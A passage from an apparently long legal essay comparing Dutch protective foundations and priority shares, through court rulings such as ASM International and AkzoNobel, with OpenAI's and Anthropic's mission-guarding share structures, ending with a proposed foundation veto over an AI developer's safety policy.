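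They and VEB asked the Enterprise Chamber to take away the foundation's votes and order an investigation. On 20 May 2008 the court stopped the next day's vote on the directors, but did not rule on the foundation's shares. According to Computable (2008), both sides had to return on 23 June to describe a possible compromise, and shareholders would get another chance by 15 July to dismiss the chief executive.

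The talks continued for almost a year and satisfied neither side. ASM International reported that shareholders cancelled the preference shares at the 2009 annual meeting and gave the foundation a new option. By then the foundation had held more than a quarter of the votes for about a year, and no judge had decided whether it should have taken them.

On 5 August 2009, the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation into ASM International's affairs since January 2006 and, according to Computable, the grant of the option between 1996 and 1998. VEB (2010) reports that the court criticised the supervisory directors for a lack of transparency and for not being critical enough of management. The court thought they should have mediated between the management board and the two investors. It also doubted whether the foundation's board was independent. The foundation and the founder appealed, VEB recounts,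 while the investigators the court had named in November began work.

On 9 July 2010 the Supreme Court quashed the order. It held that strategy is a matter for the management board, which does not have to involve shareholders in its decisions beforehand unless the law or the articles require it. The supervisory board has to supervise and advise management, but the justice minister's answers to questions about the ruling confirm that this does not include a duty to mediate (Tweede Kamer, 2010). Individual shareholders can ask questions at the general meeting, but have no right to demand information outside it.

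The Supreme Court also ruled that the foundation's exercise of the option was not part of ASM International's policy, and that the foundation did not count as a party that helped to determine that policy. The foundation's conduct therefore could not give the Enterprise Chamber a reason to doubt that the company was being run properly. According to the comment printed with the law report, anyone who wants to hold the foundation's directors to account has to start a separate case in another court.

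The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Enterprise Chamber, which in 2011 also rejected the investors' narrow reading of the option. The investigators had meanwhile lost the legal basis for their work, and the minister told parliament that they should still be paid.

### Whether anyone can review the foundation's decision

The Supreme Court's position has some logic. Dutch law expects a protective foundation to be independent of the company, and it would be odd to demand this independence and then blame the company for the foundation's decisions. But the company's decisions and the foundation's are closely connected. The company creates the foundation, agrees the terms of the option, often pays the foundation's costs, and benefits from its votes. If the Enterprise Chamber cannot consider the exercise of the option, it must judge a takeover defence without its most important step.

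The Advocate General, who advises the Supreme Court, had agreed with the Enterprise Chamber on this point. Chazen and Werdmuller report that several leading commentators criticised the Supreme Court's ruling, and that the parties' litigation strategy may have contributed to it by allowing the court to view the foundation's conduct separately from the company's resistance to the investors. A future opponent might do better to present the exercise of the option as a central part of the company's defensive strategy. The critics are most convincing where the foundation and the company worked closely together, and at ASM International the foundation had consulted both company boards before it acted.

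VEB, the Dutch investors' association, found the ruling very disappointing and thought it partly undid several years of progress in corporate governance. According to the comment in the law report, the Supreme Court gave companies legal certainty, but boards may become more rigid towards large shareholders.

The reform of the inquiry procedure in January 2013 may have narrowed the gap. Chazen and Werdmuller write that an inquiry can now also examine the conduct of a company's shareholders. A foundation becomes a shareholder when it takes its shares, so the Enterprise Chamber could presumably examine how the foundation votes and how long it holds them. It is less clear whether the court could examine the decision to exercise the option, because the foundation makes that decision before it owns any of the shares. Almost three years after the reform, the two lawyers still treated the courts'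 authority over a foundation's votes as unresolved. No court seems to have had the chance to settle the question in a later exercise of an option.

The explanatory memorandum to the reform, published by the Tweede Kamer, says that court proceedings should not leave the parties uncertain for too long. Having one court review the company's conduct and another review the foundation's works against this aim, especially when both cases are about the same shareholders' meeting.

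The gap also affects the pension fund that wanted one new supervisory director at Lindeboom. Its complaint about the foundation's decision may not be enough to start an inquiry, so it should rely on what the company did, such as the chief executive's call to the foundation's chair and the company's failure to propose cancelling the shares. If the Enterprise Chamber found reason to doubt the company's policy on these grounds, it could still order the foundation not to vote in the meantime. Alternatively, the fund could sue the foundation in summary proceedings before a district court, where the ASM International ruling would not bar the claim.

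### AkzoNobel

In the spring of 2017 the American paint maker PPG made three proposals to take over AkzoNobel. AkzoNobel's boards rejected all three and declined to negotiate. The activist investor Elliott, with support from other shareholders, asked the company to call a meeting to dismiss Antony Burgmans, the chairman of the supervisory board. When AkzoNobel refused, Elliott asked the Enterprise Chamber to order the meeting.

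The court ruled against Elliott on 29 May. It regarded the proposed dismissal as a way of changing AkzoNobel's response to PPG, and that response was part of the strategy, which was for the boards to decide. The boards had to consider PPG's proposals carefully but did not have to negotiate. PPG gave up a few days later. That summer Elliott tried again to obtain a meeting, through the Amsterdam district court, and lost there too.

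The reasoning in AkzoNobel is close to that in Stork, but the circumstances were less favourable to the company. Centaurus and Paulson wanted to break up Stork under their own plan, whereas Elliott wanted AkzoNobel's boards to negotiate with a bidder, whose offer they could still have rejected after the talks. If shareholders cannot even vote on removing a chairman for refusing to negotiate, the Stork doctrine goes well beyond preventing investors from dictating strategy. The counterargument is that removing him for this reason would have put heavy pressure on the remaining directors to sell.

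The priority foundation played no direct part in this result. Its rights concern nominations and amendments of the articles, so it could not have prevented Burgmans's dismissal if a majority had voted for it. It could then have made a binding nomination for his successor, with the candidate chosen by four of his former colleagues on the supervisory board. That prospect may have made a dismissal less attractive to Elliott, but Elliott pursued one anyway.

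AkzoNobel stayed independent in 2017 largely because Dutch courts leave strategy to the board. Since 2021 a board in its position can also invoke the 250-day response period. Both protections help whichever directors are in office. If AkzoNobel's boards had wanted to accept PPG's offer and drop a long-standing commitment to its employees, shareholders who objected would have met the same obstacles as Elliott did. A foundation that guards a mission therefore cannot rely on this case law, because it may have to resist the directors whom the courts protect.

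### Few rulings on priority rights

Dutch courts have had few chances to rule on how a foundation used a priority right. The Enterprise Chamber's 2017 ruling on the newspaper publisher Telegraaf Media Groep also came out of a takeover fight, but mainly concerned how the company's boards treated two rival bidders. Nobody has reported a refusal by the holders of the priority shares at Tony's Chocolonely, Yandex or DPG Media, and an unused veto does not lead to lawsuits. The lack of cases therefore does not prove that courts would respect a controversial veto.

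For now, a founder has to reason from the cases on preference shares, which are an imperfect guide. Stork suggests that a court will read the documents closely and hold the foundation to them. If Lindeboom's articles require approval for changes to the purpose clause, a judge would probably not extend that requirement to a sale of the laboratory that designs the company's filters. The RNA test is less helpful, because its requirement that a defence be temporary does not apply to rights in the articles.

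The ASM International ruling might not apply to a veto. The Supreme Court could treat the exercise of the option as an outsider's decision because the foundation had no place in the company's organisation at the time. The holder of a priority share has one, because the meeting of priority shareholders is a body of the company. When that meeting refuses to approve an amendment, the refusal looks much more like part of the company's own affairs, and the Enterprise Chamber might be willing to investigate it. If so, a court could review a veto more easily than the exercise of an option, although the veto is the more limited power. A priority foundation should therefore record its reasons for refusing approval as carefully as a protective foundation does before taking shares.

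| Case | Device | Threat | Order | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stork, Enterprise Chamber, January 2007 | Option on preference shares, for half the votes | Two funds wanted to dismiss the supervisory board and break up the company | Foundation had to give up its shares; no vote on dismissal; investigation; three extra supervisory directors | Option agreement did not cover activists; shareholders could not use dismissal to push through their strategy |
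| ASM International, Enterprise Chamber, May 2008 | Option on preference shares, for about 29% of the votes | Two investors wanted to replace the chief executive and the supervisory board | No vote on dismissal for the time being; no ruling on the shares | Both sides were to look for a compromise |
| ASM International, Enterprise Chamber, August 2009 | The same option | The same dispute | Investigation, including the grant of the option | Supervisory directors lacked transparency and did not mediate; doubts about the foundation's independence |
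| ASM International, Supreme Court, July 2010 | The same option | The same dispute | Quashed the investigation order and sent the case back | Strategy belongs to the board; no duty to mediate; exercising the option was not company policy |
| AkzoNobel, Enterprise Chamber, May 2017 | Priority shares, which the foundation did not use | PPG's proposals, and Elliott's attempt to dismiss the chairman | Refused to order a shareholders' meeting | The response to a bidder is part of strategy, which belongs to the boards |

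## How OpenAI's and Anthropic's special shares compare

Two American AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have special shares whose holders are meant to protect the company's mission. Both are Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public purpose in its charter (its articles). The special shares give their holders power over who sits on the board. A Dutch priority share can also let its holder veto particular decisions.

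### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later raised money through a for-profit subsidiary. In October 2025 it turned that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, holds Class N shares that let it appoint and remove all of OpenAI Group's directors. It also received about a quarter of the company's equity.

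The Foundation's board has a safety and security committee, which oversees how the company develops and releases models. The committee can demand extra safeguards or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. This power is more direct than that of the Class N shares, because the committee can act without first replacing any directors. When Delaware's attorney general let the restructuring go ahead, she described the committee's powers and a rule that the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security.

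The overlap between the two boards weakens these protections. After the restructuring, they had the same members, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, with one exception. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, was a full member of only the Foundation's board. If the company's directors neglected the mission, almost the same people would have to decide, as Foundation directors, whether to remove themselves. AkzoNobel's priority foundation has a similar defect. The Foundation's equity creates another conflict, since a delay that lowers OpenAI's value also makes the Foundation poorer.

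OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus. It filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026). SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* reports that Altman has since ruled out a listing before 2027. American rules require the company to publish its prospectus at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. OpenAI might change the terms of its special shares when it lists, as Anthropic did.

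### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

Anthropic, which makes Claude, set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, written by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust, explains that Delaware law allows a trust to serve a purpose instead of beneficiaries. In this respect the trust resembles a Dutch foundation. Its purpose mirrors the company's own, which is to combine profit with developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Like the continuity clause of PostNL's foundation, this purpose is broad enough to justify very different decisions.

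Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees in office choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. The Trust has five voting trustees, who serve one-year terms so that their colleagues regularly reconsider them. They can ask the company for information, but it may withhold some, for example to protect customers' secrets. The company and long-standing groups of large stockholders can go to court to enforce the Trust's terms. The designers mention no such right for employees or the public.

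The Trust's power comes from its Class T stock. In the original design, the trustees elected one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes a charter provision with a $6 billion fundraising milestone, which the company had passed by November 2024. According to the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October (*Form S-1*, 2026), the Trust now "generally" elects and removes a majority of the board's directors. It has no vote on other matters put to stockholders generally, and no economic rights.

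This is stronger than a Dutch binding nomination, because other shareholders cannot overturn the Trust's choice in an ordinary vote. But the word "generally" may allow for an important exception. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi describes one of the Trust's seats as "trickier" than the others, so the trustees may not be free to choose the whole majority.

The listing also gave Anthropic's seven co-founders a single Class F share, held through their company, Founder LLC. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Anthropic completed the listing on 20 November, with 1.127 billion ordinary (Class A) shares sold at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic 2026). The buyers cannot outvote the founders, even together with every other Class A holder. The founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A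 shares between them, based on figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* that include some stock options, so their combined voting power is above 50.1%.

The Class F share resembles Dutch protective preference shares in that it carries many votes but almost no economic value, and its votes keep pace with new ordinary shares. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports Anthropic's warning that the structure could also make an unwanted merger or tender offer more difficult. But a Dutch foundation can take its votes only in response to a threat and must give them up afterwards, whereas Anthropic's founders can vote on anything as long as at least three of them remain in Founder LLC. If the number stays below three for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company redeems the share for nothing (International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns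 of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*).

The seven founders decide the Class F vote by majority, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot cast it alone. If there is no majority, the share's vote generally follows the split among Class A holders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

### Who can take the Trust's power away

Under the 2023 design, the trustees and the stockholders could agree to change the Trust's rights. Until the Trust could elect a majority of the board, the trustees and directors could also agree to change them. A supermajority of stockholders could change them without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority grew over time. The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter call this last route a "kill switch" in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). They noted in May 2026 that its full details were not public.

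The listing appears to have changed who can overrule the Trust. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders can do so if the employees join them. Employees vote through Class E shares, which Anthropic allots almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. The employees with the most votes may therefore have less of their own money at stake, but they still work for the company the Trust is supposed to watch.

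Because the Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from having an independent nominating and governance committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic uses the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

### Neither holder is known to have a veto over the safety policy

The published rights of Anthropic's Trust cover the choice of directors, access to information, and advance notice of certain key board decisions. Under the company's 2024 safety policy, the board had to consult the Trust before changing the policy, but did not need the Trust's consent. The Trust also cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. OpenAI's safety committee can stop the release of a model under a weakened policy, but no published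 term requires the committee's or the Foundation's approval for the policy change itself.

Suppose Anthropic had five directors, three of them elected by the Trust, and the board voted on whether to drop a promise to delay releasing models that fail a certain test. If one of the Trust's directors voted with the two it did not elect to drop the promise, the board would drop it. The trustees could replace that director, and the new majority could restore the promise, but the company might have released a model that failed the test by then. The trustees could not have ordered the director to vote against the change, because directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, whoever elected them. If a Dutch foundation had a right to approve the same decision, the board could not lawfully drop the promise until the foundation agreed.

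Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. OpenAI's equivalent committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation rather than to the company's board.

| Device | Holder | What it covers | Directors or direct consent | Who can override the holder | Court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
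| OpenAI's Class N shares | OpenAI Foundation | All directors | Directors, though the Foundation's safety committee can stop a release itself | No investor vote; two states' attorneys general supervise the Foundation | Mainly Delaware's |
| Anthropic's Class T share | Long-Term Benefit Trust | A majority of directors | Directors | Founders with employees, on thezvi's reading | Delaware's |
| Anthropic's Class F share | Founder LLC | 50.1% of votes on general matters | General votes, including on the other directors | Nobody in an ordinary vote | Delaware's |
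| Dutch priority share | Usually a foundation | Decisions listed in the articles | Either | For nominations, usually two thirds of the votes; for amendments, normally nobody | Enterprise Chamber or a district court |
| Dutch option on preference shares | Protective foundation | Every shareholder vote while it holds the shares | General votes | Practically all ordinary shareholders together | The same, though the Enterprise Chamber's power over the exercise is doubtful |

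### Fried and Reiter's case against mission guardians

Fried and Reiter argue that a mission's guardians may not only give way to investors, as critics usually expect, but also do too much. A company cannot reward guardians for benefiting humanity, because nobody can measure that the way they measure profit. If the guardians choose their own successors, investors also cannot replace them when they judge badly. The guardians may then both harm investors and bring about the opposite of what they wanted, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

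Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For two decades the two sides settled their disputes privately. In July 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew their Israeli licensee's contract. Counter-boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several American states followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream in Israel permanently, although the directors had meant to end those sales.

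In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, apparently in part because they thought the safety mission required it. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that he returned five days later, after a campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees who held valuable equity, and that two of the three directors who had fired him resigned. Fried and Reiter, who count the whole board, say that all but one of the original directors left. They add that the most safety-minded researchers eventually left too, some to start possible competitors.

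The crisis endangered the investors' money, but it also supports the older criticism. The directors had full legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and may have been reckless to use it, but the dismissal lasted less than a week because the people who supplied OpenAI's money and labour could overrule them in practice. The researchers' departure did not obviously defeat the mission, since OpenAI's stated aim was to benefit humanity rather than to keep its staff. One safety leader who quit in 2024, Jan Leike, went to Anthropic. More competitors might speed up a dangerous race or give safety-minded researchers more influence.

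Fried and Reiter also acknowledge that two failures are a small sample. They say only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have had guardians with a mission sharply opposed to investors' interests. Dutch protective foundations fall outside this definition because they defend a company's continuity, but they too have overridden investors. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

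Fried and Reiter think the risk of double trouble may explain Anthropic's kill switch, which lets investors remove harmful guardians but makes the guardians less able to protect the mission. That explanation fitted the company better before its listing. If thezvi is right, the founders and employees can now use the switch, and outside investors probably cannot use it without them.

After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors that the same could not happen at Anthropic. The Trust could then elect only a minority of Anthropic's board, though it was already due to gain the power to elect a majority. It now has that power, and a board majority can normally dismiss a chief executive. If that happened, Anthropic's founders and staff might have a legal way to reverse the decision, whereas OpenAI's staff had to rely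 on pressure.

### Anthropic's lawyers and Weiss

Morley and colleagues justify the Trust by pointing out that law and custom do not yet restrain AI developers as they restrain other powerful industries. A company that wants to bind itself must therefore do so through its own constitution. They describe the Trust as a "modest experiment" that balances independence with accountability and can change if it works badly. They were Anthropic's outside counsel, so they had reason to present it favourably.

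Their argument also relies on the founders' belief that safety and commercial success go together. As long as they do, ordinary directors have good reason to protect safety. Both the Trust and the company's ability to remove or overrule it matter most when safety costs money.

In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the legal scholar Weiss is sceptical for different reasons from Fried and Reiter. He argues that investors, founders and large technology companies can influence guardians through money, computing power and knowledge, regardless of the charter's terms. Guardians who care about the public may still give in if they expect the company to fail otherwise. They may also be poor judges of technical risk because they know less than the company's insiders.

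Anthropic's finances partly support him. Google and Amazon hold its Class N shares, which have practically no votes, unlike OpenAI's shares of the same name. But thezvi quotes a newspaper's account of commitments to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, "regardless of actual usage". Anthropic would still owe this money if the trustees delayed a model. However, it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, before the listing, so it could survive a delay of some months without asking investors for more, but a long delay would be much harder.

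The trustees' competence is harder to judge from outside. Their right to information helps, but thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. That background may be enough to choose sensible directors, but deciding whether a revised safety test is weaker than the old one would require technical advisers.

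Weiss also warns that unusual structures may drive away the capital and talent that responsible AI development needs. Anthropic has so far raised large sums despite its structure, including the $93.5 billion share sale. But the buyers knew that the founders controlled the general vote and, if thezvi is right, could overrule the Trust with the employees' help. They might have paid less for shares in a company whose guardians nobody could remove.

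## Designing a foundation-held veto over an AI company's safety policy

No AI developer is known to have given a Dutch foundation a veto over its safety policy, and nobody seems to have published a plan for one. The design below is therefore an inference from Dutch law and practice, and no company or court has tested it.

The nearest published proposal is *AI Governance*, an essay by the investment fund Variant. It recommends giving a body outside management its own class of shares, with a veto over a sale of the company or the release of a model that crosses a defined risk threshold. Variant expects investors to accept a veto over a short list of actions more readily than an open-ended one, though even the limited veto could put off some later buyers of the company. Variant leaves founders to work out how the veto's holders are appointed and removed, which the Dutch experience suggests is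 the hardest part.

### Choosing the device by the threat

A founder should first identify who is likely to weaken the policy. A hostile buyer or an activist investor would do it by replacing the board. But the board may also weaken it on its own, because a competitor is ahead or a delay is costing money.

| Threat | Option on preference shares | Right to choose directors | Consent right attached to a priority share |
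| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A buyer or activist tries to replace the board | Strong, for a limited time | Strong, if shareholders cannot easily set the choice aside | Does not save the board, but the new one still needs consent |
| Shareholders vote to delete a safety clause from the articles | Can defeat the vote while the foundation holds the shares | No direct effect | Blocks the change every time |
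| The board weakens the policy | No effect on the decision itself | Works only if enough of the chosen directors object | Blocks the change until the foundation agrees |
| The board keeps the policy but ignores it | No effect on the decision itself | The foundation can choose other directors later | Works only if consent also covers releases |

The option on preference shares helps a board resist outsiders. If the board itself is the danger, the foundation needs a consent right or power over who the directors are. In an NV, the strongest power over directors it can have is a binding nomination.

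### What each device would have done to Anthropic's policy

Anthropic changed its safety policy in this way in February 2026. It had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a promise not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI, that the promise implied a pause whenever the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 removed the promise. Semafor quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

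In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still promises a delay if it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. It kept its existing safeguards, but turned protection against theft of its models by hostile states into a recommendation to the whole industry.

The policy only required the board to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving the change. No bidder, activist or shareholders' meeting was involved.

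If Anthropic had been a Dutch NV whose foundation held an option on preference shares, the foundation could not have stopped version 3.0 of the company's safety policy, because shareholders did not vote on it. The foundation could have used the option afterwards to take half the votes and try to dismiss the directors, but a court might have treated this as an attempt to dictate strategy, as in the Stork case. Anthropic was still unlisted, but the board of a listed developer could also have invoked the 250-day response period against its own foundation.

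The Trust already had some power over directors. According to Anthropic, the board had six members when Chris Liddell joined. Anthropic says that the Trust's appointees became a majority when Vas Narasimhan joined as the seventh, so they must have held three of the six seats before that, which is normally enough to prevent a majority. The Trust is not known to have objected to version 3.0. Its appointees may simply have agreed with it, and a right to choose directors protects a policy only as far as those directors want to keep it.

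A consent right attached to a priority share would have stopped the board from adopting version 3.0 without the foundation's approval, but only if it covered promises about future models. Anthropic weakened only those promises, so a clause about "lowering existing safeguards" would have missed the change. The foundation would also have had to notice an earlier change, in October 2024. According to Williams and Freund, the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but the second let it do so if a competitor was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. A foundation that had approved this exception could have preserved the pause promise in 2026, but the company could still have released the model under the exception.

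It is also uncertain whether the foundation should have refused. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. Fried and Reiter similarly expect companies without guardians to take the profitable opportunities that a guarded company gives up. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, but concluded that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. They still thought Anthropic could have committed to more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. A foundation with a veto could have demanded those commitments in return for its consent, which would probably have been the veto's most useful effect.

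Version 3.0 gave the Trust something close to a consent right. Both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report if Anthropic's decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other developers already create. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also lets the Trust request an outside review and requires its approval of the reviewers. These powers are greater than Variant's essay suggests, but they exist only in a policy that the board can change. Anthropic also publishes the reports every three to six months rather than with each release, so a model could be in use before the Trust votes.

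### Which commitments belong in the articles

Suppose Zandhoek NV, an invented and unlisted Dutch AI developer, gives a foundation a priority share to protect its safety policy. The company should not copy the whole policy into its articles. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of Anthropic's own safety policy from September 2023 to May 2026, and a ninth followed in July. Five of the nine took effect within five months. If the policy had been part of an NV's articles, each revision would have needed a shareholder vote.

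Zandhoek's articles should contain only what it does not expect to revise:

- a duty to publish a safety policy and comply with it;
- a promise not to train or release a model above the policy's danger thresholds until the required safeguards work;
- the foundation's right of consent.

The thresholds, tests and safeguards can stay in the policy. Variant would have a developer name the safety test in its charter so that a court can check whether the company ran it, but tests go out of date. Anthropic dropped the idea of having its board approve tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often. Zandhoek's articles can instead refer to "the tests most recently approved by the foundation", which a judge can identify for any date without anyone amending the articles.

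### Consent to changes and to some releases

A company and its foundation will disagree about which changes weaken a policy. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, and the new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision and argued that the dangers did not require the extra protection. Anthropic may have been right, but the change still removed a protection. If Zandhoek needed the foundation's consent only for "material" changes, its board could make a similar change alone by calling it minor.

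Zandhoek should therefore send every change to the foundation and let the foundation decide which ones weaken the policy. Changes that only add restrictions can take effect at once.

Control over the policy's text is of little use if the company alone decides when the policy applies. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Williams and Freund report that a company also has an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so triggers costly safeguards or a pause, a problem Anthropic itself had raised.

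The foundation therefore needs a say over some releases too. If it had to approve every release, its staff would spend their time on harmless updates. Zandhoek's articles could require the foundation's consent to a release only when an independent evaluator cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, when a required safeguard is not working, or when the company wants to use an exception in the policy. The rule should also cover large-scale use inside the company, because a model can do damage before any customer sees it. Zandhoek should never need consent to delay or withdraw a model.

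A right to be consulted would not be enough because, as Variant points out, the board could hear the foundation's objection and release the model anyway.

### The foundation's board, staff and money

The company must have no say in whether a foundation director still qualifies for the seat. Variant describes the case of Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever moved into a new company, Magnum, with the rest of its ice-cream business in late 2025. Magnum decided that the independent directors guarding the brand's social mission no longer met the requirements, and removed them. Their veto was still in the documents, but they could no longer use it. The dispute is before an American court.

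A cooling-off period is also necessary, because a foundation director who hopes for a senior job at the company has a reason not to annoy it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, became a trustee of Anthropic's Trust in January 2026 and later left it to become the company's Chief Global Affairs Officer, according to Anthropic, though nothing suggests that he was a compliant trustee. Zandhoek should promise not to hire a foundation director for two years after the director leaves, and the foundation should be able to enforce that promise.

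The foundation also needs technical staff who can interpret safety tests, because if it relies on briefings alone, management decides what it hears. Anthropic now briefs its Trust regularly and shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Zandhoek's foundation should have the same unredacted reports, the raw test results, access to the model before release and a way for employees to write to it directly. Its own staff can then repeat the most important tests.

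This foundation would cost far more than the one at Lindeboom. Suppose Zandhoek's foundation pays five directors €80,000 each and six technical staff €350,000 each, and spends €1.5 million on outside tests and €1 million on lawyers, insurance and security. That comes to €5 million a year. A reserve of €25 million would cover three years and leave €10 million for litigation. Zandhoek should fund the reserve before training its first model above a threshold, and top it up every year. If it pays late, it should not be able to release any model that needs consent until it has paid. The foundation should not invest the money in AI companies, because refusing consent might then reduce its own wealth.

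### Deadlines, updates and overrides

AI models age quickly, so a foundation that takes six months to decide has in effect refused. Deadlines of ten working days for a policy change and twenty for a model, with one extension, would be demanding but possible for a foundation with its own staff. The articles must also specify what happens if the foundation does not answer. For a safety veto, silence should count as refusal, because a delay is usually easier to reverse than a release, and a neglected foundation would protect nothing if silence counted as approval. This rule could let a neglected foundation stop the company by accident, so the company needs a quick way to replace missing foundation directors.

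Some rules will become pointless or even harmful. A safeguard designed for one kind of attack may prevent security researchers from using the model to defend against another. The foundation's purpose clause should therefore allow it to approve a replacement that protects at least as well against the same danger. A full review every two years would make the foundation and the company look for outdated rules.

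The policy should also have an exception for when competitors act recklessly, since the problem Anthropic described is real. Under Anthropic's old policy, the company decided whether to use the exception. At Zandhoek, the foundation would decide, after hearing evidence about what the competitor is doing and whether another model from Zandhoek would reduce the danger.

The hardest choice is who can overrule the foundation. If nobody can, five people may persist in a serious mistake, but if shareholders can do it quickly, they will do it when a veto becomes expensive. Employees can also put pressure on a board. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, 700 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, as Fried and Reiter record.

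Zandhoek could deny shareholders any power to override the foundation's veto but let them replace its directors. Replacement would require 80% of the votes at two meetings at least a year apart, and outside bodies would choose the successors. A determined majority could eventually get a more agreeable foundation, although it would have to maintain its support for at least a year and could not choose the new directors itself. This is a real weakness, but it seems worth accepting so that shareholders can remove directors who judge badly.

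### Why permanent preference votes would not work

The RNA test in principle allows a defensive share issue only for a limited time. It therefore fits badly with letting the foundation hold half the votes permanently through preference shares, which a founder might prefer because it looks stronger than a list of consent rights. The commercial pressure to weaken a safety policy lasts as long as the company has competitors, so a foundation that gave this pressure as its reason for holding the shares could never say when it would return them.

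Proportionality is also a problem, because the foundation would vote on dividends, mergers and the accounts to protect one document, the safety policy. Even then, it could not order the board to keep the policy unchanged.

A consent right in the articles need not be temporary, and it covers only the decisions listed there. A foundation can also lawfully hold long-term voting control if that control is part of the company's ownership. Variant gives the example of the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, whose foundation holds about 77% of the votes and 28% of the equity. That foundation has a large financial interest in the company and did not get its votes cheaply to fend off a threat.

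### Moving the design to Delaware

Most American developers would want to keep their Delaware company. A Dutch foundation can hold shares in a foreign company, and Houthoff notes that the foundation can have its registered address abroad as long as its official seat is in the Netherlands. The Dutch courts could still remove a director of the foundation, but the Enterprise Chamber could not order an inquiry into the Delaware company.

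Delaware law provides a reasonable basis for the veto itself. According to Variant, a company cannot amend away a share class's rights unless that class votes for the change. The charter must also cover mergers and moves to another state. The Trade Desk, an advertising company, had a clause requiring a two-thirds vote for certain changes, but the clause did not mention leaving Delaware, and in 2024 a court let the company move to Nevada by simple majority.

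The founder should create the veto early and openly. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a defence that the founders of Craigslist, a classified advertising site, had used to try to protect its culture against eBay, a minority shareholder. The court held that directors of an ordinary company may not protect a culture at shareholders' expense. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to consider a mission, but hardly anyone can make them do so. Only holders of at least 2% of the shares, or of $2 million worth in a listed company, can sue over the balance between mission and profit, and they can win an order but no damages. A foundation with one share would not qualify, so it would need to rely on its own rights in the charter and on a contract with the company.

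| What Dutch law offers | What a Delaware company would have to write in |
| --- | --- |
| An inquiry by court-appointed investigators | The foundation may appoint an independent investigator, with access to staff, records and models, at the company's expense |
| Immediate measures during the case | A disputed release or policy change waits until a judge or arbitrator has decided, within 30 days |
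| Resolutions without the required approval are void | A change without consent has no effect, and the company must restore the old policy and withdraw the model |
| A temporary director with a deciding vote | After a finding of breach, the foundation's share elects extra directors until the company has repaired the breach |
| Removal of foundation directors by a district court | Nothing extra for a Dutch foundation; an American trust needs its own removal procedure |

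These clauses would not fully replace the Enterprise Chamber, because an arbitrator can generally do only what the contract allows, while that court can devise a measure for a situation nobody foresaw. Although a company can withdraw a model from its own servers, it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. The automatic waiting period is therefore the most important of these terms.

### A specimen term sheet

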